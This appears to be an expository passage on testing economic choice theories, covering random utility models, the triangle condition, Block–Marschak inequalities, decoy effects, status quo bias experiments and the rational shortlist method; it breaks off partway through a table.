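Testing a stricter theory of the shoppers' preferences produced more evidence of consistency. Cherchye and colleagues assumed quasi-linear utility, which means that each extra unit of money left for other purchases is worth the same to the consumer, however much she has left. The median CCEI fell from 0.97 to 0.84 because fewer patterns of spending fit this theory. But random choices are also less likely to fit it, and the share of shoppers for whom the test rejected random choice at the 1% level rose from 10% to 24%.

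## Testing choices that vary when repeated

The tests in the previous sections assume that an agent would make the same choice again from the same menu or budget, but people often don't. Ok and Tserenjigmid list reasons including mistakes, imperfect perception or attention, and a liking for randomness. A restaurant customer may also be indifferent between two dishes, or her choice may depend on something the observer did not record, such as the weather.

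A single contrary choice proves little when choices vary. Suppose Boris chooses soup over pasta, pasta over salad, and soup over salad, each nine times in ten. If his choices are independent, an observer who sees one choice from each pair will record a cycle 9% of the time. To find out whether the cycle is real, the observer has to offer each pair repeatedly and estimate the probability of each choice.

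### Random utility

In a random utility model, the agent draws an ordering from a probability distribution each time she chooses, and takes the highest-ranked option available. Three dishes can be strictly ordered in six ways, so the model consists of six probabilities that add up to 1. The probability that she takes soup from a menu is the total probability of the orderings that rank soup above everything else on the menu.

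The distribution must be the same for every menu. Otherwise the tester could explain any choices by assuming different orderings for different menus.

*Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) points out that the distribution can describe one person whose tastes vary or a population of people with different tastes. In a population, the combined choices of inconsistent people can fit a random utility model. If each of the 24 choice functions on three dishes is equally common among the canteen's customers, every dish on a menu gets an equal share of choices. A random utility model in which the six orderings of the dishes are equally likely predicts the same shares, although 18 of the 24 choice functions are inconsistent.

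### The triangle condition

For choices from pairs, the main test is the triangle condition. The tester adds up the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and z over x. Under random utility, the sum must lie between 1 and 2.

| Probability of each of the three results | Sum | Fits random utility? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | No |
| 1 (the cycle in Boris's recorded choices) | 3 | No |

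The limits hold because no ordering contains a cycle. An ordering that ranks x above y and y above z cannot rank z above x, so every ordering satisfies at most two of the three comparisons. It also satisfies at least one, because otherwise it would contain the reverse cycle. The sum of the probabilities is the average number of comparisons that the drawn ordering satisfies, so it must lie between 1 and 2.

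If each of the three probabilities is 0.6, the agent could use each of the orderings xyz, yzx and zxy with probability 4/15, and each of the other three with probability 1/15. Two orderings in the first group and one in the second rank x above y, so the probability of choosing x over y is 4/15 + 4/15 + 1/15 = 9/15, or 0.6. The same is true of the other two comparisons.

Her most frequent choices form a cycle, although every ordering she draws is transitive. The same thing happens in the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, give an example with three equal groups of people, who rank the options xyz, yzx and zxy respectively. Two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x. These proportions add up to 2, the maximum under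 random utility, so random utility cannot produce a stronger cycle with equal majorities.

Some researchers instead test weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if the agent takes x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she also takes x over z at least half the time. The agent at 0.6 violates this condition. So did four of the 26 people whose choices Ok and Tserenjigmid analysed, although random utility could explain those choices. An agent can also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but fail the triangle condition. For example, if she always takes soup over pasta and pasta over salad, but takes salad over soup 40% of the time, her sum is 2.4.

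For pairs drawn from up to five options, choices fit random utility exactly when every set of three options satisfies the triangle condition. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied this test to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose from each of ten pairs up to 15 times. It reports that their preferences varied but were transitive.

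### Regularity and the Block–Marschak inequalities

With larger menus, random utility also implies regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing any option already on it. An ordering that puts soup first on the full menu also puts it first on {x, z}, so the agent must choose soup from {x, z} at least as often as from the full menu. If all probabilities are 0 or 1, regularity is the same as Sen's alpha.

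Regularity implies the triangle condition. When the three probabilities are 0.7 each, every dish belongs to a pair from which the agent takes it only 30% of the time. By regularity, she can take it from the full menu at most 30% of the time. The three dishes would then account for at most 90% of her choices, which is impossible because she always takes one of them.

With three dishes, probabilities that satisfy regularity on every menu always fit random utility. With four they may not. Suppose the canteen adds bread, and a customer takes soup with these probabilities:

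| Menu | Probability of taking soup |
|---|---|
| Soup, pasta | 0.5 |
| Soup, pasta, salad | 0.4 |
| Soup, pasta, bread | 0.4 |
| Soup, pasta, salad, bread | 0.2 |

Soup's probability never rises when the canteen adds a dish. But adding only salad lowers it by 0.1, so the orderings that rank salad above soup and soup above pasta have a total probability of 0.1. The same is true of bread. Adding both can lower soup's probability by at most 0.2, so she should still take soup from the full menu at least 30% of the time.

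The Block–Marschak inequalities rule out such cases. Let T be the set of all options and P(x | B) the probability of choosing x from menu B. For every menu A and every option x in it, they require

Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) P(x | B) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every menu B that contains all of A, and |B| is the number of options in B. For soup and A = {soup, pasta}, this gives 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the customer violates the condition. Under random utility, the sum is the probability of drawing an ordering that ranks x above the rest of A but below everything outside A. A probability cannot be negative.

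Henry David Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that random utility implies these inequalities. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978: if the observer knows the choice probabilities for every menu and they satisfy all the inequalities, some distribution over orderings produces those probabilities. The inequalities are therefore a complete test of random utility, just as Arrow's theorem provides a complete test of a single preference ordering.

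### Luce's model and the two buses

In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed a simpler model. Each option has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on the menu. If soup has weight 3, pasta 2 and salad 1, the agent chooses soup with probability 3/5 when the menu is soup and pasta, and with probability 3/6 when it includes all three.

This is a random utility model, because the agent can draw a ranking by picking the top option with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picking the next from those that remain, and so on. The multinomial logit model, common in economics and marketing, has the same form.

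Luce's model implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is stronger than regularity. This condition requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to be the same whatever else is on the menu. Here the agent chooses soup one and a half times as often as pasta, whether or not salad is available.

In a standard counterexample to Luce's model, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. If the two buses have equal weights, the model predicts that she will use each option one-third of the time. But someone who doesn't care about the colour of the bus will probably still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The ratio of car trips to red bus trips then rises from 1 to 2, which violates independence.

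Her choices still fit random utility, because she ranks the car first half the time and last the other half, and is equally likely to rank either bus above the other. Regularity also holds, because no existing option becomes more likely to be chosen when the company adds the blue bus.

### The attraction effect

Amos Tversky found similar violations of independence in experiments in the 1970s. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* recounts that Luce then described regularity as the one axiom that no data had yet violated. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that people violated it too.

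The attraction effect involves a target, a competitor and a decoy that is worse than the target in every way but not worse than the competitor in every way. For example, the target is a car that costs $25,000 and gets 35 miles per gallon, the competitor costs $20,000 and gets 30, and the decoy costs $27,000 and gets 34. Hardly anyone should want the decoy, but adding it can make people choose the target more often, which no random utility model allows.

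Many later experiments instead use two menus of three options, each with a decoy for a different target. If regularity holds, each car's share with its decoy is at most its share when only the two cars are offered. The two cars' shares without a decoy add up to 100%, so the target's average share across the two menus cannot exceed 50%.

In *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) point out that many of these experiments left choices of the decoy out of the calculation. If 48% choose the target, 40% the competitor and 12% the decoy on each menu, the target's share is 55% when decoy choices are excluded. That share violates independence, but the target's 48% share of all choices does not violate regularity.

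Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed four studies with the decoy included. In a study of consumer products, the target's average share was between 58% and 64%, which clearly violates regularity. In a study where people judged which rectangle was largest, it was between 48% and 53%, which is no longer evidence of a violation. The effect remained in the other two studies but was generally smaller than originally reported.

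*The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists reports of the attraction effect in gambles, movements, animals' choices and the behaviour of slime mould, but notes that more recent work has questioned how robust the effect is when people choose consumer products. The effect also varies between people. In *Attraction to similar options*, 38 subjects chose the target 52% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance, but individual rates ranged from 38% to 68%. Only seven subjects differed significantly from 50%, and some of those seven chose the competitor more often.

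*Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou, 2021) found no attraction effect when each subject made a single choice between lotteries for real money. Of 74 subjects who chose between two lotteries, 66% took the safer one. Of another 78 who were also offered a worse version of the safer lottery, 54% took the safer one. The drop was not statistically significant, but an attraction effect would have been a rise.

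People may also respond to a decoy because it gives them useful information, as when a diner infers from frog's legs on the menu that the steak is probably safe. In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, the decoy effect was stronger when the feature the experimenters varied better predicted the outcome people wanted. The effect may therefore be weaker in experiments where the decoy gives people no useful information. Other theories explain the effect by choice in stages or by limited attention.

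### Allowing for sampling error

An observer sees how often an agent chose each option, which only approximates the underlying probability. If the true probabilities in the triangle condition add up to exactly 2, the observed frequencies will often add up to slightly more. A tester therefore has to check whether a violation is too large to be due to chance.

Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, developed a general test for this. For the canteen, it works as follows:

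1. List the choices that each of the six orderings would produce from every menu.
2. Find the weighted average of these six lists that comes closest to the observed frequencies.
3. Square the distance between the two and multiply it by the number of observations. If the frequencies fit random utility exactly, the result is 0.
4. Simulate new samples from an agent who fits random utility, and see how often chance alone produces a result at least as large.

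The last step is difficult because the result behaves differently when the true probabilities are close to the limit of what random utility allows. Kitamura and Stoye deal with this by giving every ordering at least a small weight in the simulations.

The test also works for budgets, with consistent patterns of purchases in place of the orderings, and does not require data on the same people over time. Suppose everyone in a town has 10 to spend on two goods. At prices (2, 1), 60% buy more of the first good than the second, and at prices (1, 2), 50% buy more of the second than the first. If tastes in the town have not changed, at least 10% of people would buy more of the expensive good both times, which violates GARP. For two such budgets, random utility requires only that these two shares add up to no more than 100%.

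Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to British household spending from 1975 to 1999, in overlapping periods of seven or eight years. The estimated shares usually violated random utility, but none of the 75 tests gave a p-value below 0.13. In one case, two shares that should have totaled at most 1 totaled 1.006. Inconsistent households can cancel each other out in these shares, so the results do not show that every household was consistent.

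The largest of these tests required a list of more than 300,000 consistent patterns. Turansick (2025), in *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models*, proposes an equivalent test that avoids much of this computation by describing the allowed probabilities with inequalities instead of listing every pattern.

A tester can also calculate a Bayes factor. The tester starts with a range of possible choice probabilities and works out how likely they are to satisfy random utility before and after seeing the data. The Bayes factor in favour of random utility is the probability after seeing the data divided by the probability before. If all choice probabilities for the three pairs are equally likely at the start, two-thirds of the possibilities satisfy the triangle condition, so even perfect data can give a Bayes factor of at most 1.5, which is weak evidence. Conditions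 on larger menus rule out much more, so passing them is stronger evidence.

*Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2020) tested all the Block–Marschak inequalities. Each of 141 people chose six times from each of the 26 menus of two or more lotteries that can be made from a set of five. The lotteries resembled ones that Tversky had designed in 1969 to produce cycles. Four people's choices gave strong evidence against random utility. For most of the others, the evidence favoured random utility, but only moderately at best.

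Both kinds of test usually assume that repeated choices are independent. But a person who remembers her last answer may repeat it, and a tired person may choose carelessly. The 2024 experiment by McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober avoids this problem by showing each person only one menu from each set of options, and showing each menu to 40 people. A tester can also draw many separate answers from a language model.

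### Measuring the distance from stochastic rationality

The distance in Kitamura and Stoye's test can also measure how inconsistent the choices are. In the example with probabilities of 0.7, the closest probabilities that satisfy the triangle condition are 2/3 each, so each would have to change by about 0.03. In Boris's cycle, where the probabilities are 1, each would have to change by 1/3, which is ten times as much.

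Ok and Tserenjigmid object that this measure treats every random utility model as fully rational. Suppose a customer ranks soup above pasta above salad on half of all days, and the reverse on the other half. Her distance from random utility is 0, but she chooses pasta half the time when the only other dish is soup or salad, and never when both are available.

One method turns choice probabilities into a choice correspondence, which gives the acceptable options in each menu. The tester picks a threshold between 0 and 1 and counts an option as acceptable if its choice probability, divided by that of the agent's most frequent choice from the menu, is at least the threshold. The tester then checks whether some preference, possibly incomplete, explains the acceptable options, and repeats this for every threshold. One agent counts as at least as rational as another if she passes at every threshold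 where the other does.

Two agents choose each dish equally often from the full menu, but their choices from pairs form a cycle. The first agent chooses the winning dish in each pair 60% of the time, and the second does so 70% of the time. The first chooses the losing dish two-thirds as often as the winner, so she fails at thresholds above 2/3. The second fails at thresholds above 3/7, so she is less rational by this measure. Someone who chooses every dish equally often from every menu passes at all thresholds, since she could be indifferent among the dishes.

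The customer with opposite rankings fails the test at every threshold. Both dishes are acceptable in every pair, so no preference could explain why she never chooses pasta from the full menu. Ok and Tserenjigmid would compare her to a politician who tosses a coin each day to decide whether to argue as a Republican or a socialist, unless her ranking depends on something the tester could record, such as the weather.

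## Testing for a bias towards the current option

A tester who records only menus and choices can also miss the effect of the status quo, the option the agent ends up with if she does nothing. Suppose the canteen keeps a standing order for each regular and serves that dish unless the customer asks for another. If Boris's standing order was soup when he chose from {x, y}, pasta for {y, z}, salad for {x, z} and soup for the full menu, he made all four choices by saying nothing. His cycle would then show only that he tends to keep what he has, a tendency economists call status quo bias.

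To test for this bias, the tester offers the same menu first with no status quo and then with each option in turn as the status quo. A menu of three dishes therefore needs four versions. If the status quo makes no difference, people choose the same dish in all four. The tester should assign the status quo herself, preferably at random, because in everyday life it is usually something people chose earlier, and they may keep it because they still like it best.

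### Experiments with an assigned status quo

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, ran this test with a questionnaire given to 486 unpaid students at Boston University and Harvard. (This is William Samuelson, not Paul, who started revealed preference theory.) In one version of a question, the students imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among four ways to invest it. In other versions, they imagined inheriting a portfolio with a large part already in one of the four, and decided whether to change it. They were told that taxes and fees on any change would be insignificant.

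The table shows how often subjects chose some of the options when they had four to choose from.

| Option | It is the status quo | No status quo | Another option is the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Shares in a moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| A red car | 53% | 22% | 15% |
| 70% of a safety budget for cars, 30% for roads | 52% | 18% | 16% |

The percentages fell in this order for 46 of the 66 options in the study, which also used menus of two and three. On average, each option kept 83% of the share it had without a status quo, and the status quo gained the remaining 17 percentage points. So an option that half the subjects would choose from a pair without a status quo gets about 59% when it is the status quo, and one of four equally popular options goes from 25% to about 38%. Each subject saw only one version of a question, so these results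 cannot identify which individuals were biased.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with Americans recruited online. A first sample of 311 people answered two of the questions, and a second sample of 316 answered all four. Before choosing, participants had to show that they understood the scenario and knew what the status quo was.

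The bias appeared again in the questions about the safety budget, the investments and a choice between jobs at different colleges. It was strong for the safety budget, where the odds of choosing an option were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the status quo. It was weaker for the investments, and not statistically significant for every option. The fourth question, about the colour of a car, produced little or no bias. Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons, which they did not test: changing the colour costs nothing, most people know which colours they like, and the buyer had not chosen the status quo colour, which was the one the dealer had available.

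These questionnaires only asked people to imagine a status quo, but in 1989 Jack Knetsch gave his subjects real goods. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) reports that about half of the subjects who simply chose between two goods took the first one, while about 90% of those who were given the first good kept it when offered the second in exchange. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler have argued that the procedure used in experiments of this kind can itself produce the result. For example, subjects may see the good as a gift that it would be rude to return, or may assume that the experimenter gave them the better one.

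Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou's experiment with lotteries for real money found a strong status quo bias but no attraction effect. More people chose the riskier of two lotteries when it was the status quo.

### Health plans, pensions and insurance

Outside the laboratory, few people change their decisions. Between 1985 and 1986, for example, only 3.8% of Harvard employees switched to a different health plan, and 3.6% did so the following year. But the others may have stayed because their plan still suited them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore compared long-standing employees with new ones, who had no existing plan. Harvard had added several plans since 1980, so if long-standing employees had kept up with the alternatives, people of the same age should have chosen similar plans regardless of when they joined.

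In every age group, employees who had enrolled before 1980 were between two and just over four times as likely to be in the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan as those who enrolled in 1985 or 1986. Among employees aged 32 to 41, for example, the shares were 33% and 12%. About ten times as many people would have had to switch plans each year to bring the earlier enrollees' choices close to those of the newer ones.

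Some of this persistence may have had a good reason. Blue Cross let patients choose their own doctor, so leaving it could mean losing a doctor they had seen for years. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that let them keep their doctor, 466 of its members moved to it within a year. They made up about 5% of all enrolled employees and raised the share who changed plans that year to 8.1%.

Members of the pension funds for American university teachers could change, at no cost, how they divided future contributions between bonds and shares, but after an average of 12 years only 28% had ever done so. New and old members of the same age, however, divided their money in much the same way. The low rate of change is therefore weak evidence of bias, because most of the old members already had what they would probably have chosen as new ones.

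A default can also act as the status quo for people who have never made a choice. In a 1993 study of car insurance that Xiao and colleagues describe, drivers in Pennsylvania had a full right to sue after an accident unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. In New Jersey the default was a limited right, and only 20% paid more for the full one. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large would be surprising if the default had no effect. Masatlioglu and Ok find the evidence on American workplace pensions particularly striking, since employees tend to stay with whatever plan their employer sets as the default.

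### Axioms for choice with a status quo

If a tester could explain any choice by pointing to the status quo, the explanation would be empty. To prevent this, Masatlioglu and Ok, who published a first version of their theory in 2005, state which choices a person with status quo bias can make. Their main model rests on three axioms:

- WARP for a fixed status quo: her choices satisfy WARP across all menus with the same status quo, and across all menus without one.
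- Weak status quo bias: if she would leave x for y when they are the only two options, she would also choose y over x without a status quo. If she would choose y over x without a status quo, she would also keep y when it is the status quo.
- Status quo irrelevance: the status quo x does not affect her choice from a menu if two things are true. She would never insist on keeping x, whichever of the other options she could have instead, and without a status quo she would choose at least one of them over x.

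Under the third axiom, a status quo that is bad enough should not affect the choice. If someone must choose between a job in Boston, a job in San Diego and becoming homeless, she should make the same choice whether or not she would become homeless by doing nothing.

Masatlioglu and Ok prove that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if she chooses as though she had a utility function U and, for each status quo x, a set Q(x) containing x and the options she is willing to leave it for. Without a status quo, she takes the option on the menu with the highest U. When x is the status quo, she takes the option with the highest U among the options on the menu that are in Q(x). With infinitely many options, the theorem also needs a continuity condition.

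Suppose someone takes exactly one option from each of a finite number of menus. By Arrow's theorem, her choices without a status quo give an ordering, which U represents. Let Q(x) contain x and every option y that she takes from {x, y} when x is the status quo. Suppose she faces a larger menu, still with x as the status quo. If she takes y from it, then by WARP she also takes y from {x, y}, so y is in Q(x). She therefore never takes an option outside Q(x), and by WARP, removing those options from the menu doesn't change her choice.

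If only x remains, she keeps it. Otherwise, she would leave x for any other option that remains, and by weak status quo bias she would also choose that option over x if she had no status quo. Status quo irrelevance then implies that she chooses as if she had no status quo, so she takes the remaining option with the highest U.

The smaller Q(x) is, the stronger the bias. If Q(x) contains every option, the status quo makes no difference. If it contains only x, she never leaves x, however good the alternatives are.

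The third axiom is the most doubtful. Masatlioglu and Ok note that someone who is sure to leave her job in New York may still compare her offers with that job, and may prefer the offer in Boston because Boston is also a big city on the East Coast. They report an experiment by Masatlioglu and Neslihan Uler in which 75% to 85% of subjects satisfied the axiom, depending on the treatment.

### Comparing options on several criteria

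The sets Q(x) and Q(y) can be unrelated in this model. For example, a customer whose standing order is salad might choose soup from the full menu, but if soup were her standing order, she would switch to pasta. She would then get from salad to pasta in two steps but not in one.

A stronger axiom, strong status quo bias, rules this out. It requires that if she takes y from a menu when x is the status quo, she takes only y from the same menu when y is the status quo. It also requires that she never leaves a status quo for something she likes only equally well. Under this axiom, if she would leave salad for soup and soup for pasta, she must also be willing to leave salad for pasta.

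If this axiom replaces the weak one and the number of options is finite, she behaves as if she scored each option on one or more criteria and chose the one with the highest total. When there is a status quo, she first rules out every option that scores below it on at least one criterion.

Suppose a customer judges dishes by taste and nutrition:

| Dish | Taste | Nutrition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
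| Soup (x) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Pasta (y) | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Salad (z) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

With no standing order, she takes pasta from the full menu. If soup is her standing order, she rules out pasta because it is less nutritious than soup. Only salad is at least as good as soup on both criteria, so she takes salad. If her standing order is pasta or salad, she keeps it, because every other dish is worse on at least one criterion.

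When soup is the status quo, she takes salad instead of pasta, so the soup affects her choice even though she does not keep it. Measuring only how often people keep their standing order would miss this effect. The tester also doesn't need to know the criteria beforehand, because the theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist whenever the choices satisfy the axioms.

### Which cycles the model allows

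Boris's choices from the three pairs fit the model if he kept his standing order each time, because the tester can then suppose that each Q contains only the status quo. The model predicts that the cycle will disappear if she offers him the pairs again with no standing orders.

The same three choices do not fit the model if he gave up his standing order each time, leaving pasta for soup, salad for pasta, and soup for salad. An agent in this model leaves a status quo only for something with at least as high a U, and someone who takes exactly one dish from each menu leaves it only for something with a higher U. Soup would have to rank above pasta, pasta above salad, and salad above soup, which no utility function allows. The professor in the money pump also went round in a circle, trading his contract three times and ending up with the one he started with. Status quo bias therefore cannot explain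 his behaviour, and a strong enough bias would have stopped him from accepting the first offer.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

The best-known rival explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1991 model, the agent compares each option with the status quo one criterion at a time and adds up the gains and losses. The value of option y when x is the status quo is Σ uᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ), where yᵢ and xᵢ are the two options' scores on criterion i, and uᵢ gives a loss more weight than an equal gain.

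Suppose losses count two and a half times as much as gains, and the customer's standing order is soup. Pasta scores 5 points higher than soup on taste and 1 point lower on nutrition, for a net gain of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Salad scores 1 point higher on each, for a net gain of 2. She chooses pasta, because a large enough gain can make up for a loss. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model with several criteria, however, no gain in taste can make up for worse nutrition.

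Another explanation is that switching takes effort or money. If it takes the same amount for every alternative, an agent who switches chooses the option she would have chosen without a status quo. If switching takes 1 point off the value of each alternative, the customer switches from soup to pasta, since 12 − 1 is more than 8.

Other theories start from incomplete preferences. Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 that someone who cannot compare an alternative with the status quo keeps the status quo, and switches only to something clearly better. Masatlioglu and Ok note that their model with several criteria is closely related to his. If the customer cannot weigh taste against nutrition, she switches from soup to salad in both theories.

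In theories of decision avoidance, people keep the status quo to avoid a difficult choice. *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias* (Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu, 2016) describes a version in which the agent leaves the status quo only for an option she considers at least as good as everything else on the menu. If soup is the status quo and salad is the only alternative, she takes salad. But if pasta is also available, she cannot decide between pasta and salad, so she keeps the soup, although she knows salad is better than soup.

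Finally, she may not notice all the alternatives. People usually know what they already have, so they notice it even on a long menu. Sen Geng ran an experiment that recorded what people looked at on a screen, and found that they were more likely to look at the default than at other options and looked at it for longer.

The table shows what the customer would choose according to each explanation.

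| Explanation | Soup and salad, soup is the status quo | All three dishes, soup is the status quo | All three dishes, salad is the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be as good on every criterion | Salad | Salad | Salad |
| Loss aversion, losses count 2.5 times | Salad | Pasta | Salad |
| Switching cost of 1 point | Salad | Pasta | Pasta |
| Decision avoidance | Salad | Soup | Salad |
| Limited attention, if she notices only soup and the status quo on the full menu | Salad | Soup | Salad |

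These menus do not distinguish the last two explanations, which is one reason why it helps to record where people look.

### Loss aversion can work against the status quo

Economists often treat status quo bias as a result of loss aversion, but Masatlioglu and Ok show that the Tversky–Kahneman model can predict the opposite. In their example, a person who has no mug and no money can choose either a mug and $100 or just $103. Gaining a mug is worth 1 to her, losing one is worth −2, and gaining m dollars is worth m^0.8. She takes the mug and $100 because together they are worth 1 + 100^0.8 ≈ 40.81, slightly more than 103^0.8 ≈ 40.76.

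Now the mug and the $100 are her status quo, and she can still exchange them for $103. Losing the mug is worth −2, but gaining $3 is worth 3^0.8 ≈ 2.4, so she makes the exchange. She gives up an option as soon as she owns it, which violates weak status quo bias. This happens because each extra dollar adds less value as the gain grows, so $3 is worth much more on its own than when added to a gain of $100.

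The example depends on treating the person with no possessions as having no status quo. The Tversky–Kahneman model always requires a reference point, and Masatlioglu and Ok show that choosing a different one does not remove the problem. Their own model avoids the problem by describing choices without a status quo as a separate case. Their model also applies to options such as political candidates, which a tester cannot easily score on separate criteria.

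The two theories also make different predictions about the endowment effect, the finding that people demand more money to give up a good than they would pay to get it. Loss aversion always implies this gap, but weak status quo bias does not, provided that the agent is willing to trade in either direction at the price where she values the good and the money equally. The gap tends to disappear among experienced traders. If they still show status quo bias in other choices, loss aversion cannot explain that bias. Strong status quo bias also implies a gap, so it cannot explain these traders' behavior either.

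### Larger menus and risky status quos

Choice overload is the tendency to keep the status quo, or choose nothing, when there are too many alternatives. In a well-known 2000 study, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that supermarket shoppers were more likely to buy jam when a display had 6 kinds than when it had 24. Dean and colleagues point out that this study did not vary the status quo, so its result could have other explanations.

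They therefore ran an experiment with lotteries for real money. They first offered each subject a target lottery and two much worse ones, and the lottery the subject chose became the status quo for the second stage. Nearly everyone chose the target. At the second stage, subjects could keep the status quo or switch to another lottery. Each subject did this once with a single alternative and once with 19. The larger menu added 18 lotteries that were clearly worse than either the original alternative or the status quo, so subjects had no good reason to treat the two menus differently.

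| Behaviour | Subjects (of 66) |
|---|---|
| Made the same choice from both menus | 39 |
| Kept the status quo only on the larger menu | 19 |
| Kept the status quo only on the smaller menu | 4 |
| Took one of the clearly worse lotteries | 4 |

The subjects in the second and third rows violated WARP for a fixed status quo, so Masatlioglu and Ok's model cannot explain their choices. If they had chosen at random between the two good lotteries, the two rows would have had about the same number of people. Dean and colleagues reject this at the 1% level.

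Limited attention predicts the difference if people who notice an option on a long menu would also notice it on a short one. They may overlook the alternative among 19 lotteries and keep the status quo. But if they notice it there and prefer it, they should also choose it when it is the only alternative.

A second experiment tested whether attention is enough to explain the effect of a status quo. Subjects chose among three lotteries:

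- a safe one that paid $6 for certain;
- a mildly risky one that paid $4 or $9 with equal probability;
- a riskier one that paid $4 with probability 80% and $20 with probability 20%.

Without a status quo, 4 of 23 subjects (17%) chose the riskiest lottery. When the mildly risky lottery was the status quo, 16 of 32 subjects in a different group (50%) chose the riskiest one. The difference was statistically significant, although the groups were small. The status quo could not have made another option more popular if it only attracted attention to itself, gave people a way to avoid deciding, or imposed the same switching cost on every alternative.

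Masatlioglu and Ok's model does allow this result. Some people may prefer the safe lottery when they have no status quo, but not want to give up a chance of $9 for a certain $6. So they choose between the two risky lotteries and take the riskier one. The customer who takes salad instead of pasta when soup is her standing order behaves the same way.

Dean and colleagues combine the two explanations. Let A(S) be the options that the agent notices on menu S. When x is the status quo, she maximizes U over (A(S) ∪ {x}) ∩ Q(x), which means she takes the best option in Q(x) that she either notices or already has. The combined model allows both experimental results but excludes some behaviour. For example, if she leaves x for y on a large menu, she must also leave x for y when they are the only options. In the first experiment, 88% of subjects were consistent with the combined model, but the test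 was not demanding because each person made only two choices.

The combination also implies that whoever sets defaults can sometimes move people to an option they prefer by offering them fewer options at first. Suppose people start with no health insurance and prefer full cover to basic cover, and basic cover to none. They will not move directly from no insurance to full cover, and they overlook the basic plan when they see both plans at once. They therefore stay uninsured if a government offers both plans together, but take the basic plan if the government offers only that plan first. Basic cover is then their status quo, and they accept full cover when the government offers it later.

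### When keeping the status quo is a mistake

Keeping the status quo is often sensible. Switching may not be worth the trouble or expense, an unfamiliar option may turn out badly, and comparing the alternatives takes time even if the switch itself is free. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that someone who once compared the options carefully but has forgotten why she chose as she did can still reasonably assume that she had good reasons. The subjects who kept their lottery when shown 19 others may have thought that reading them all was not worth a few dollars.

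These reasons depend on the circumstances, so a tester can check them. If people keep the current option because they trust an earlier decision, they should stop favoring it when they learn that the tester assigned it at random. If switching costs are the reason, the bias should disappear when switching is free. In the survey of university pension members, only one in three said that their original division of contributions had been an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess, so most had little reason to trust that decision.

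Other reasons are harder to defend. People may continue with a failing plan because they have already spent money on it, although the money is gone whatever they do next. They may also stick with what is normal because they would regret a bad result more if they had done something unusual. Samuelson and Zeckhauser give the example of parents who would never leave a sleeping baby home alone during a 15-minute errand, in case of fire, but would take the baby in the car, which is arguably about ten times as dangerous.

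Status quo bias can even prevent losses for someone whose preferences are incomplete. Suppose the customer cannot say how much nutrition she would give up for better taste. If she will swap dishes whenever neither is clearly better, she may exchange salad for pasta and then pasta for soup, ending up with a dish worse than salad on both criteria. This cannot happen if she switches only to a dish that is at least as good on both. But if the total score does measure what she wants, the same rule makes her keep salad, with a total of 10, when she could have had pasta, with a total of 12.

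## Testing for choice in successive stages

Status quo bias can explain Boris's cycle only if he had a standing order and kept it each time. If the cycle remains after the tester removes the standing orders, Boris may be choosing in stages, first eliminating some dishes and then judging the rest by a different standard. In *Sequentially rationalizable choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) worked out which choices such a procedure can produce and how to test for it.

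They were trying to explain cycles in experiments. In a 1991 experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, between 14% and 29% of choices were cyclical and 64% of subjects had at least one cycle. Choosing at random from three pairs also gives a cycle one time in four, so these figures alone do not show that the subjects were following a rule.

### The rational shortlist method

An agent who uses the rational shortlist method has two criteria and applies them in the same order to every menu:

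1. She eliminates every option that is worse than some other option on the menu by the first criterion.
2. Among the options that remain, she takes the one that is better than all the others by the second criterion.

For example, a cautious investor may eliminate portfolios that are too risky compared with the others on offer, then choose the remaining one with the highest expected return. Let max(S; P) be the options in S that no other option in S beats by criterion P. If P₁ is her risk criterion and P₂ ranks portfolios by expected return, her choice from S is max(max(S; P₁); P₂).

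The first criterion usually leaves some pairs unranked. If it ordered all the options, only one would remain after the first stage, and the chooser would be maximizing a preference. In the general version of the model, neither criterion has to be transitive.

Suppose Boris first looks at value for money. Pasta and salad cost the same but the pasta is a bigger portion, so he eliminates salad whenever pasta is available. He cannot compare soup with either of them on value. He then chooses the healthiest remaining dish, and he considers salad the healthiest, followed by soup and then pasta.

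| Menu | Left after the first stage | Choice |
|---|---|---|
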